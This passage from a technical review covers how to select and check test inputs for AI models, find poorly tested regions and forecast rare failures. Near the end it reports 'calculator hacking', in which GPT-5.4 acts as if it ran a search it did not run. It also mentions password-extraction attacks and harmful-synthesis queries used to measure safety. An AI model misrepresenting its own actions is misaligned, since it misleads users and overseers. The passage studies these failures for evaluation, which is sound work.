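The κ that worked best for mathematics was the worst for the multilingual task, where it did worse than random selection. The median rule gave a reasonable setting for both tasks, though not the best for either. One suggested explanation is that a large κ makes the selection crowd around a few of the target examples. At the extreme, where only the closest match counts, every example the method picked for a task in seven languages was in English.

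The selected examples also helped larger models. Across five tasks and three model sizes, ICLHerd beat the strongest rival method in 13 of 15 comparisons, even though all the features came from the smallest model. This suggests that an evaluator without access to a model's hidden states might use those of a smaller open model. But examples that are good for training may not be good for testing, so an evaluator should check a kernel built this way against actual scores.

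### Selecting prompts with a similarity graph

*Consistent and Distinctive* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) studies test prompts and varies the embeddings and the similarity threshold on a much larger scale. It treats each prompt as a point in a graph and uses a distance threshold to decide which points to link. It then looks for a maximum independent set, the largest set of points with no links between them, to keep as many prompts as possible without near-duplicates.

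The paper is inconsistent about which prompts it links. To remove near-duplicates, the graph should link prompts that are close together, and the largest independent set in the ten-input example would then have one input of each kind. But the paper's formula links prompts whose distance is above the threshold. In the example, that would link inputs of different kinds, so the largest independent set would be the six A inputs. The study reports larger test sets at higher thresholds, which would result either from this formula or from applying the threshold to similarity instead of distance. Anyone using the method should check the code first.

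The researchers tested six embedding models, three distance measures, six thresholds and four search algorithms on four benchmarks, using results from 66 language models. They set each threshold at a percentile of the distances between prompts. The table gives average results for five of the thresholds.

| Threshold (percentile) | Prompts selected | Reduction in prompts | Rank correlation with the full benchmark |
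|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 88–93% | 0.905 |
| 20 | 118 | 80–87% | 0.942 |
| 50 | 245 | 62–70% | 0.974 |
| 80 | 429 | 37–45% | 0.992 |
| 95 | 593 | 17–23% | 0.997 |

The embeddings made less difference than the threshold. Averaged over the other settings, the correlation ranged from 0.951 to 0.983 across combinations of embedding model and distance measure, and the three large embedding models did better than the three small ones. The search algorithm hardly mattered.

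The benchmark mattered more. The average correlation was 0.993 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, but only 0.92 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Kjorvezir and colleagues explain that embedding similarity is a poorer guide to similar performance on IFEval. This is plausible, because two requests on the same topic may impose different constraints on the answer.

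The results do not show that the graph is better than random selection, because the tables contain no random subsets for comparison. Suppose models' scores on a benchmark of 1,000 prompts average 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their scores on a random 570 prompts would correlate at about 0.996 with their full scores. The correlation would be lower on IFEval, where scores are closer together, but this rough estimate makes the study's 0.992 at a similar reduction look unremarkable.

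The researchers put more weight on consistency. When they repeated the randomised searches with different starting points, the rankings agreed almost perfectly in 99.2 percent of cases. In one extreme case on IFEval, the repeated rankings agreed closely with one another but had a correlation of only 0.82 with the full benchmark. The researchers think such departures may correct the benchmark's bias towards over-represented topics.

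They may sometimes be right, but consistency isn't evidence that they are. Repeated searches of the same graph will repeat any mistake in the embeddings. If a high correlation shows that the method preserves the ranking and a low one shows that it corrects the ranking, no result could count against the method. Deciding which ranking is better requires outside evidence, such as ratings from users.

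Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that someone could try many embeddings, distance measures and thresholds, then report the combination that favours a particular model. Their own grid has 2,592 configurations, or 648 for each benchmark. They recommend that benchmark curators fix and publish all the settings before evaluating any model. They chose their own recommended combination, which has a correlation of 0.996, after seeing the results, so it may do less well on new benchmarks.

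### Checking a kernel before relying on it

The most important check is whether the model gets similar scores on inputs that the kernel counts as similar. The evaluator can run the model on a random sample of perhaps 100 inputs, or use earlier models' results if the new model is likely to resemble them. The evaluator then compares how often results match within similar pairs and within other pairs. A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the model's average score.

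In the example, two inputs of the same kind both pass or both fail 77 percent of the time on average, compared with 45 percent for inputs of different kinds. The kernel therefore predicts agreement, but a kernel that merges B and C looks almost as good, with 72 percent and 46 percent. An input from B and an input from C agree only 40 percent of the time, yet such pairs barely affect the average because they are just three of the 21 that this kernel counts as similar.

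An average can therefore hide the mistakes that matter most for rare inputs. The evaluator should also look at individual pairs with high similarity and opposite results, and run each input several times to rule out chance. After enough runs, the B inputs would pass about 60 percent of the time and C would still never pass. This works only if C is in the sample, so the check cannot rule out mistakes about kinds of input too rare to appear there.

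The same sample can help to set the bandwidth. The evaluator uses half of the results to predict the other half, giving more weight to similar inputs, and keeps the bandwidth with the smallest error. If no bandwidth does better than predicting the average score for every input, there is no evidence that the kernel is useful for this model. The evaluator needs a few more held-out inputs to test the final choice, because the best of several bandwidths will look slightly better than it is. The uncertainty should also reflect the number of inputs, not the number of pairs. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, but each input appears in 99 of them, so the pairs are not independent.

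The evaluator can repeat the selection with other kernels, such as one with half the bandwidth, one with a different embedding model and one based on runs of characters. Two unrelated selections of 100 inputs from a pool of 10,000 would share one input on average, so a large overlap means the kernels largely agree. A small overlap is harder to interpret, because two sets can contain different inputs from the same regions. Calculating the MMD or covering radius of each set under the other kernels is more informative. If a set looks complete under one kernel but has a large gap under another, the evaluator can read some of the inputs in the gap and decide whether the difference matters. Agreement between two embedding models is weaker evidence if both were trained on similar data.

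The evaluator should do all of this before the main evaluation. They can then record the embedding model, kernel, bandwidth, selection method and any random seed, and publish them with the results. If the pilot included one of the models under comparison, the evaluator should disclose that too, because the settings may suit that model better than the others. When several kernels remain plausible, reporting the score under each shows readers how much the result depends on the choice.

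## How poorly tested regions are found, and whether failures lie there

An evaluator who has chosen a kernel can use it to compare the test set with the messages people send to the model. The comparison shows which kinds of message have too few tests. It uses only the texts, so it can't show whether the model handles those messages badly.

### From a usage log to new tests

The procedure has six steps:

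1. Draw a random sample of real messages and embed them with the same model as the test inputs.
2. Calculate the witness at every message (its average similarity to the log minus its average similarity to the test set), and keep the sign.
3. Take the messages with the highest values, perhaps the top 5 percent, and group them by their embeddings.
4. Have people read some messages from each group, and some from outside it, and name what sets the group apart.
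5. Write new tests that fit the name, or draw unused messages from the group, and run the model on them.
6. Add these inputs to the test set and start again from step 2.

Suppose a log holds 600 A messages, 300 B and 100 C, and the test set has 20 A inputs and 10 B inputs. The witness is +0.1 at C and negative at A and B, so the top group consists of C messages. After the evaluator adds three C tests, C makes up 3 of the 33 inputs and its witness falls to +0.009. A fourth C test makes it negative, so the procedure stops selecting C after four tests, which may be too few to learn how often the model fails on C messages.

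A gap no larger than chance would produce can still matter, so an evaluator should check how many tests a group already has before dismissing a gap there. More than a third of random test sets of 30 would have a witness of at least +0.1 somewhere, usually because they contained 15 A inputs instead of 18, or six B inputs instead of nine. Neither shortfall matters much, but a test set with no C inputs provides no evidence about the model's behaviour on C.

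People have to read the groups because a gap may not match any category that the evaluator already uses. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* gives an example from a network that generated images of handwritten digits. Human annotators had distinguished its images from real ones only 52.4 percent of the time. Images with extreme witness values showed that the network drew slightly too many slanted strokes and too few upright 1s. Counting the digits would not have revealed this, because the total share of 1s was about right. An evaluator who sorts prompts by topic could similarly have enough prompts on every topic and still miss a gap within one.

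The kernel affected how reliably the researchers could detect the difference. At the 1 percent significance level, a test using a kernel with a learned weight for each pixel detected it in all 100 repetitions. With a Gaussian kernel, the test detected it 57 percent of the time using an optimised bandwidth and 42 percent of the time using a bandwidth set by the median rule.

### Three ways to measure thin testing

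The witness compares shares, so it can overlook a rare kind of input with no tests. Two other measures look only at which tests lie nearby. One is the distance to the nearest tested input. The other is the variance that a Gaussian process leaves in its prediction of an input's score. In the earlier pool of 600 A inputs, 399 B inputs and one C input, with A, A and B as the test set, the three measures give:

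| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | −0.067 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Distance to the nearest tested input | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Remaining variance | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The variances assume that the noise in a single result and the initial uncertainty about the score both have variance 1. After m tests of the same kind, the remaining variance is 1/(m + 1). It is lower at A than at B because A has two tests, a difference that the distance to the nearest test does not reflect.

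Neither distance nor variance reflects how often people send a kind of message. The variance also stops growing a short way from the tests. With a Gaussian kernel and a single test, inputs two and 20 bandwidths away both have almost the full variance. Distance can still rank these two inputs, but the most distant inputs may be garbled. An evaluator could use distance or variance to list the regions with too few tests, then use the log to decide which are common or serious enough to test first.

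If the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance doesn't depend on the results, so three failures reduce it by exactly as much as three passes on the same inputs would. A high variance therefore means that the evaluator knows little about a region, which doesn't imply that the model performs badly there.

### Untested, failing and uncertain regions

The model's own uncertainty does not depend on how many tests the evaluator has run in a region. A classifier usually gives a confidence score with each answer, and a low score means that the model is unsure.

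| Region | How the evaluator recognises it | Case in the ten-input example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Few or no tests nearby | C, before any test | Run some tests there |
| Tested and failing | Low scores on several nearby tests | C, after three failures | Find out how far the failures extend |
| Model unsure | Low confidence, or answers that vary between runs | B, which passes 60 percent of the time | Compare the error rate with the stated confidence |

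A few tests are enough to move a region out of the first row, but not to settle whether it belongs in the second. At the 95 percent confidence level, a model that passes all three tests in a region could still have a true failure rate there as high as 63 percent, and a model that fails all three could have one as low as 37 percent.

The most dangerous inputs are those on which the model is confident but wrong, because users have no warning. Researchers call these inputs unknown unknowns. An evaluator can't find them by looking for low confidence, and they may be close to existing tests.

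### Searching for confident mistakes

Maurer and Bennette report that Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost turned the search into a game in 2015. In *Beat the Machine*, players earned money by finding websites themselves that fooled a hate-speech classifier, and earned more for confident mistakes on websites from varied addresses.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) proposed the first algorithm for finding mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. One of its examples is a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. The classifier may learn to go by colour, and then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Mistakes with a cause like this should cluster, so finding one white dog helps to find others.

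Their method first divides the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. Each group has a short description, such as the presence of certain image patches. The method then chooses a group, draws an input from it at random and asks a person for the correct label. It favours groups with a high value of:

average reward so far + √(2 × log(total queries) / queries in this group)

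The first term favours groups that have already produced mistakes, and the second favours groups with few queries. Suppose that, after 20 queries in total, one group has produced four mistakes in ten queries, and another has produced none in two. If each mistake earns a reward of 1, their values are 1.17 and 1.73, so the method tries the second group again. If it finds no mistakes there in three more queries, it returns to the first group. The full method also gives less weight to old results from a group as it uses up the group's inputs.

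The researchers tested this on film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. They searched only the inputs that the classifier had assigned to one chosen class with confidence above 0.65, and could query 20 percent of them. They used entropy to measure how unevenly the mistakes were spread over the groups. Entropy is lower when a few groups contain most of the mistakes, and it was 32 to 37 percent lower than for random groups of the same sizes. For example, a 35 percent reduction is about the difference between mistakes spread evenly over eight groups and mistakes spread evenly over four.

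The complete method earned more reward than querying inputs at random, querying the least confident predictions, or querying the inputs farthest from the training data. The last comparison is the most relevant to poorly tested regions. Even distance from the *training* data, which evaluators of language models seldom know, was a worse guide than the results of earlier queries.

However, the experiments favoured a method that looks for clusters. For three of the four data sets, the researchers created the mistakes by removing particular groups of examples from the training data. For the fourth, they trained the classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. Mistakes in a deployed model may have less clear-cut causes. The method also needs features that can distinguish the failing inputs. If the features didn't include colour, white dogs might be scattered across every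 group, and finding one would not help to find the next.

### Finding different mistakes

A search that keeps returning to where it found mistakes can report mostly near-identical ones. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, saw this when they tried the earlier method on a classifier that had seen no black cats in training. Most of the first mistakes the method found were on similar photographs of tabby cats near a cage.

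They therefore replaced the count of mistakes with a measure of how well the mistakes cover the pool:

value = sum, over all inputs in the pool, of (the model's confidence on that input) × (its similarity to the nearest mistake found)

This is facility location, except that only mistakes can represent other inputs. In the ten-input example, once the evaluator has found a mistake in B, a second mistake there adds nothing, but the mistake at C still adds value. The measure has diminishing returns, so a greedy search would have the usual guarantee if every mistake were known in advance. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate where the mistakes are. Bansal and Weld's search bases its initial estimates on the model's confidence scores and updates them as it finds mistakes in each cluster of inputs.

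On the same four kinds of data, their search achieved 24 to 46 percent more of this value than Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, partly because that method was designed for a different goal. On average, their search achieved 61 percent of the value that the all-knowing greedy search did. They report that it beat the simple strategy of querying the least confident predictions on all four data sets.

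Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found the opposite. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each of the four data sets that Bansal and Weld had released, and allowed 100 queries per sample. Querying the least confident predictions scored higher than Bansal and Weld's method on all four, even by Bansal and Weld's own measure. With so many repetitions, an unlucky starting point is unlikely to explain the result. The set-ups differed, since Bansal and Weld used test sets of up to 5,000 inputs and a smaller network for the images, but their claim to beat the simple strategy now looks doubtful.

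Maurer and Bennette attribute the result to the formula, which multiplies by the model's confidence on the *other* inputs in the pool, not on the mistake itself. An unsurprising mistake near many confident predictions can therefore be worth more than a confident mistake with few neighbours. The least confident predictions also contain more mistakes, enough to make up for those mistakes being less varied. The formula also gives full credit for neighbours that the model gets right. In the example, one B mistake covers all three B inputs, even though the model passes them 60 percent of the time.

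They also object to the definition of an unknown unknown as any mistake above a fixed confidence. A model that reports a confidence of 0.65 should be wrong 35 percent of the time, so such a mistake may only show that its scores are accurate. They look instead for overconfidence, where mistakes are more common than the scores imply. Their measure is:

discovery ratio = (mistakes found) / (sum of 1 − confidence over the queried inputs)

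If an evaluator queries 100 inputs with an average confidence of 0.8, the scores imply 20 mistakes. Finding 30 gives a ratio of 1.5.

Their own search uses a different form of facility location. Each mistake adds a reward of log(1 / (1 − confidence)), which is 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65 and 4.61 at 0.99. The search subtracts the average distance from the inputs in the pool to the nearest mistake found, which favours mistakes that are spread out. It fits a logistic regression to the results so far to guess where mistakes are.

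| Data | Bansal and Weld's gain over the earlier method | Share of the all-knowing search's value | Best discovery ratio in Maurer and Bennette's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24% | 63% | All four searches similar |
| Film-review sentiment | 43% | 59% | All four searches similar |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% | Usually Maurer and Bennette's |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% | Usually Maurer and Bennette's |

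On the photographs, their typical ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the other two. In the first two data sets, the classifiers were most overconfident just above the 0.65 threshold, which is where the simple strategy began. In the other two data sets, they were overconfident at higher scores. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which case applies, so may do best to split the first queries between low-confidence and high-confidence predictions.

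### Neuron coverage and the number of faults

Software engineers have had a similar dispute about code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. They measure it because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never reaches. *DeepXplore* (2017) extended the idea to neural networks with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, all 10,000 test images together reached only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent coverage in three networks. On another data set, the full test set reached 100 percent, so the measure couldn't show whether further tests would add anything.

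Later criteria measure coverage more finely. One divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts values outside the range seen in training. All of the criteria treat internal behaviour as untested if no test has triggered it, but researchers disagree about whether triggering more of it finds more faults.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found a significant positive correlation between coverage of "critical pathways" and the share of failed tests in every network it examined. This supports a link between coverage and failure, but the criterion counts only the routes through the network that the method identifies as critical. The result is therefore better evidence that some internal behaviour is associated with failure than that broader coverage reveals more faults.

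Most of the other evidence is unfavourable. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title. Yan and colleagues found that searching for defects using coverage uncovers fewer of them than using the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to cause a mistake. However, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found that retraining a network with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered. Coverage-driven search may therefore find defects that gradient-based search misses.

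In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues compared coverage with input diversity by checking whether test sets that scored higher on each contained more faults. They used four image data sets and five networks, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 images. Their preferred measure of diversity is the determinant from determinantal point processes, calculated on features from a separate image model, so it doesn't require running the tested network.

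The researchers counted faults rather than wrong answers, so twenty wrong answers with the same cause would count as one fault. They grouped the mistakes by image features and type of error, and treated each group as a fault. The determinant was positively correlated with the number of faults, whereas the researchers found the coverage criteria to be unrelated to faults.

On a collection of clothing images, the coverage criteria correlated only weakly with the faults of one network, LeNet-4. Across six criteria and five sizes of test set, the correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.36. Only two of the 30 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. The standard deviation of the features, another measure of diversity, did no better, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.18. An evaluator who wants a diverse test set therefore has to choose a good measure of diversity.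 The determinant may have had an advantage, because the researchers defined faults partly by image features, and a test set that is spread out in one set of features tends to reach more groups in a similar one.

To explain why earlier studies had supported coverage, Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that many of them used adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make the network fail. These inputs can produce unusual activity inside the network as well as wrong answers. Studies using natural inputs had not found the same correlation between coverage and failures. An evaluator who cares about ordinary users should therefore give more weight to the natural inputs.

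### Coverage, diversity and finding faults as separate aims

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that researchers have often confused these three aims. They review a leading criterion from 2023, which measures how widely neurons' values vary and how they vary together. Its developers judged criteria partly by whether adversarial test sets received higher coverage than ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues object that a set of edge cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves most ordinary inputs untested.

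They also show that the criterion's score can fall when an evaluator adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two inputs. The developers dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the reviewers' experiments, changing the order lowered it by up to 10.42 percent.

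The MMD can also get worse when an evaluator closes a gap, as it did after adding C to A, A and B. This is reasonable for a measure of proportions, but it makes the MMD a misleading record of progress in finding gaps. The distance from each input to its nearest test is a better record because it never rises when the evaluator adds a test.

None of these studies directly compares failure rates in regions with many tests and regions with few. The nearest evidence is that spreading inputs out, by a suitable measure, finds more distinct faults, while reaching more of a network's internal states usually doesn't. There is also no general reason for a model to fail more often where one evaluator has few tests. It might if the evaluator and the developer drew on the same benchmarks, since the gaps in the test set would then resemble the gaps in the training data. Otherwise, the reason to test a gap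 is that its failure rate is unknown.

### Grouping failures into weaknesses

Slice discovery starts from the model's results instead of gaps in testing. The evaluator runs the model on many inputs with known answers, looks for groups of inputs, called slices, on which it fails unusually often, and tries to describe what the inputs in each slice have in common. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' groups of similar mistakes are a simple version, but to calculate a failure rate, the evaluator also needs the similar inputs that the model got right.

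Slice discovery can't find failures in regions with no results, so it complements the witness function rather than replacing it. In the ten-input example, it could show that the model fails more often on B than on A, but it would find C only if the evaluator had already tested C.

The worst slice in a list will usually look worse than it is. Suppose an evaluator divides 200 inputs into 20 slices of ten, and the model's true failure rate is 20 percent in every slice. There is about an even chance that at least one slice will show five or more failures. A method that searches thousands of possible slices will find some that look even worse by chance. The evaluator therefore has to test each suspected weakness on new inputs.

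A slice is useful only if people can tell what it contains. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that short descriptions would help designers to understand a classifier's mistakes and prevent them, for instance by switching the classifier off for certain inputs. To illustrate this, they inspected three groups of photographs themselves and identified them as white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The search had concentrated on the two groups of dogs, which were missing from the training data. The researchers recognised these groups knowing what they had removed, so the example doesn't show that someone without that knowledge would arrive at the right description.

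An evaluator can check this with two people. One reads the slice and writes a description, such as "questions that give dates in two formats". The other sees only the description and writes 20 new inputs that fit it and 20 similar inputs that don't. If the model fails much more often on the first 20, the description matches a real weakness. If it doesn't, the description may be wrong or the original slice may have arisen by chance. The same check works for the names people give to gaps in a test set, but there the new inputs only have to fall in the gap.

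### Applying the searches to language models

The searches for unknown unknowns assume that the model gives a label and a confidence score. A language model may instead write a page of text, and the evaluator may not have access to its probabilities. Huang and colleagues' *ProEval* needs neither a label nor a confidence score from the model, because it works from predicted scores. Like Lakkaraju and colleagues' search, it looks both where mistakes seem likely and where the predictions are uncertain. This uncertainty is the evaluator's, so the search can select inputs on which the model itself is confident.

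Consistency is another possible substitute for confidence. The evaluator runs each input several times and checks whether the answers agree, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose each input in the ten-input example has one right answer and one wrong one, and the model answers it four times. All four answers match about 66 percent of the time for an A input and 16 percent for a B input. They always match for C, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

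An evaluator who has people grade only the inputs with varying answers would therefore never find the failure on C. Grading only those with matching answers, about five in ten, would find it every time but miss most of the unreliable B inputs. When grading costs much more than running the model, it may be worth running every input several times and then grading some of each type.

Consistency is only a rough guide. Two differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so someone has to decide which ones match. A model set to give its most likely answer every time would look perfectly consistent, even where it is unsure. The evaluator should first check, on a random sample with known answers, whether consistent answers are more often right.

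## What can be said about behaviour that no available input reaches

Every selection method chooses from a pool. If the pool lacks a kind of input, that kind cannot become a prototype or a criticism, and no score calculated on the pool will show the gap. In the ten-input example, suppose people also send the model a kind of message, D, that the evaluator never collected. Running all ten inputs gives an MMD of 0 and a covering radius of 0, the best possible values, but no evidence about how the model responds to D.

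Sampling at random from the pool does not help, because the margin of error also applies only to the pool. Comparing the pool with a usage log can reveal the gap only if the log contains a D message. But an evaluator with a random sample of real usage can estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is.

### How often random tests miss a region

If a region receives a share p of usage, the chance that n independent random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the region receives 1 percent of usage and we run 300 tests, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

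| Region's share of usage | Chance that 300 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | About 30,000 |

If a region receives a fraction p of usage, an evaluator needs about 3/p random tests to have a 95 percent chance that at least one falls in it. Conversely, if none of 300 random tests falls in a region, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the region receives no more than about 1 percent of usage.

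Reaching a region does not guarantee seeing a failure there. If the model fails on half the inputs in the 1 percent region, 300 tests have a 22 percent chance of showing no such failure. The tests also have to be independent. Thirty conversations of ten messages each provide 300 messages, but if every message in a conversation belongs to the same region, there are only 30 independent draws, and the chance of missing the region rises to 74 percent.

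### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

These calculations concern one region at a time. Good–Turing estimation gives the total share of usage that belongs to kinds missing from a sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. The rule, as *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives it, is:

estimated share of unseen kinds = (number of kinds that appear exactly once) / (sample size)

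Suppose an evaluator draws 300 messages at random from real usage, sorts them into kinds and counts how often each kind appears:

| Times a kind appears | Number of kinds | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 6 | 12 |
| Three times | 4 | 12 |
| Four or more times | 18 | 264 |

The estimate is 12/300, or 4 percent. If we set aside one of the 300 messages at random, the chance that its kind does not appear among the other 299 is 12 in 300. That message is a random draw from usage, as the next user's message would be, so about 4 percent of new messages should also belong to kinds the sample lacks.

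That 4 percent almost certainly includes more than one kind, since 300 tests would miss a single kind with 4 percent of usage only about five times in a million. It could be 40 kinds with 0.1 percent each. The estimate doesn't identify them. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* notes that the method treats all unseen kinds alike, and that dividing the share among them requires knowing how many there are.

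The true unseen share varies from sample to sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound that holds for any distribution. With 300 draws, the unseen share exceeds its expected value by 10 percentage points or more in at most 5 percent of samples. The bound is loose, and with 3,000 draws the margin falls to about three points.

The draws must be independent. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested the method on short word sequences and found its estimates inexact. The suggested reason is that language is "clumpy", meaning that a rare word that appears once in a text is likely to appear again soon. Messages can be clumpy too. If one customer pastes the same unusual error log five times, that kind of message no longer counts as appearing once, and the estimate comes out too low.

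Before counting, the evaluator also needs an agreed list of kinds, or at least a fixed rule for deciding when two messages are of the same kind, because the estimate depends on this choice. If every different wording counts as a separate kind, nearly all 300 messages appear once and the estimate is close to 100 percent. If the only kinds are questions and requests, the estimate is 0.

For the same reasons, the method does not work on a curated test set. In the ten-input example, a set with one input of each kind gives an estimate of 100 percent, and a set with two A inputs and two B inputs gives 0, although it lacks C. Both numbers reflect how the evaluator chose the inputs. Random draws from a benchmark pool satisfy the independence condition, but the evaluator can use them only to estimate what the sample lacks compared with the pool, not what the pool lacks compared with real usage.

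An evaluator can count kinds of failure instead of kinds of message. If graders check 10,000 random conversations and find five kinds of failure that each occur exactly once, new kinds of failure should appear in about five of the next 10,000 conversations. This estimate covers only failures that the graders can recognise.

### Forecasting the worst case from ordinary tests

A model may answer billions of messages after release, far more than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures at that scale from tests that show none. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so they use the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the first hundred answers are harmless.

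They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and record how rare each score is in the test set. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall along a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries. The result might look like this:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
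|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | Tests |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Tests |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | Forecast |

In this example, the logarithm of the probability halves whenever the number of queries rises tenfold. An evaluator who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably not see the behaviour, but the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it about a third of the time.

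To test the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

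Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled up to 500 answers per query and looked for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

The forecast assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The researchers ensured this by randomly splitting one collection of generated queries. Any kind of query the generator never produced was missing from both parts, so the accuracy figures cannot reflect it. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, because the researchers had to run the larger set to check them.

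### When the forecast is too low

Even when test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, a small test set may lack a rare kind of input that is very likely to appear in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) constructs an example in which a model is instructed to keep a password secret and 0.32 percent of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks about 87 percent of the time, while a deployment set of 891 contains at least one about 94 percent of the time. If the test set contains no attacks, a line fitted to it describes only ordinary prompts, and the worst case in deployment lies far above that line.

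They also tried the method on real prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The score was based on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Missing kinds of prompt may not be the only cause, since the forecast is also too low if the highest scores follow a curve that bends upwards.

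Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict a model's scores on rare inputs if its scores on common ones carry little information about them. They propose fine-tuning the model until its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the total squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets. But the training needs large sets that include the rare prompts, so someone still has to find those prompts first.

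*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap, the rare answers to queries the evaluator already has. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the queries, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per query, at least one was harmful for 74 percent.

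Sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute, so researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method reached similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

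Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen queries, and report close agreement. But the unseen queries were a random 70 percent of 7,725 queries made by rewording each of 309 originals 25 times. The test set would therefore have contained other versions of nearly every unseen query, and the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Forecasting the worst case under these conditions is much easier than forecasting behaviour on a new kind of query.

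### Adding inputs from real usage

The most direct way to enlarge a pool is to add real user messages. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply and used another model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

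OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) predicts how often a new model will misbehave by simulating its deployment. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual content. For those kinds, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 percent. The predicted frequencies were typically off by a factor of 1.5. However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds, though it did better where the frequency had changed substantially.

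The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations and concluded that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service, rather than from outdated messages. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even when a pool contains the right message, the model can fail to show the behaviour if the tools around it work differently in the simulation.

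The sample also left out a lot of usage:

- It excluded users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files.
- It excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and the coding product Codex.
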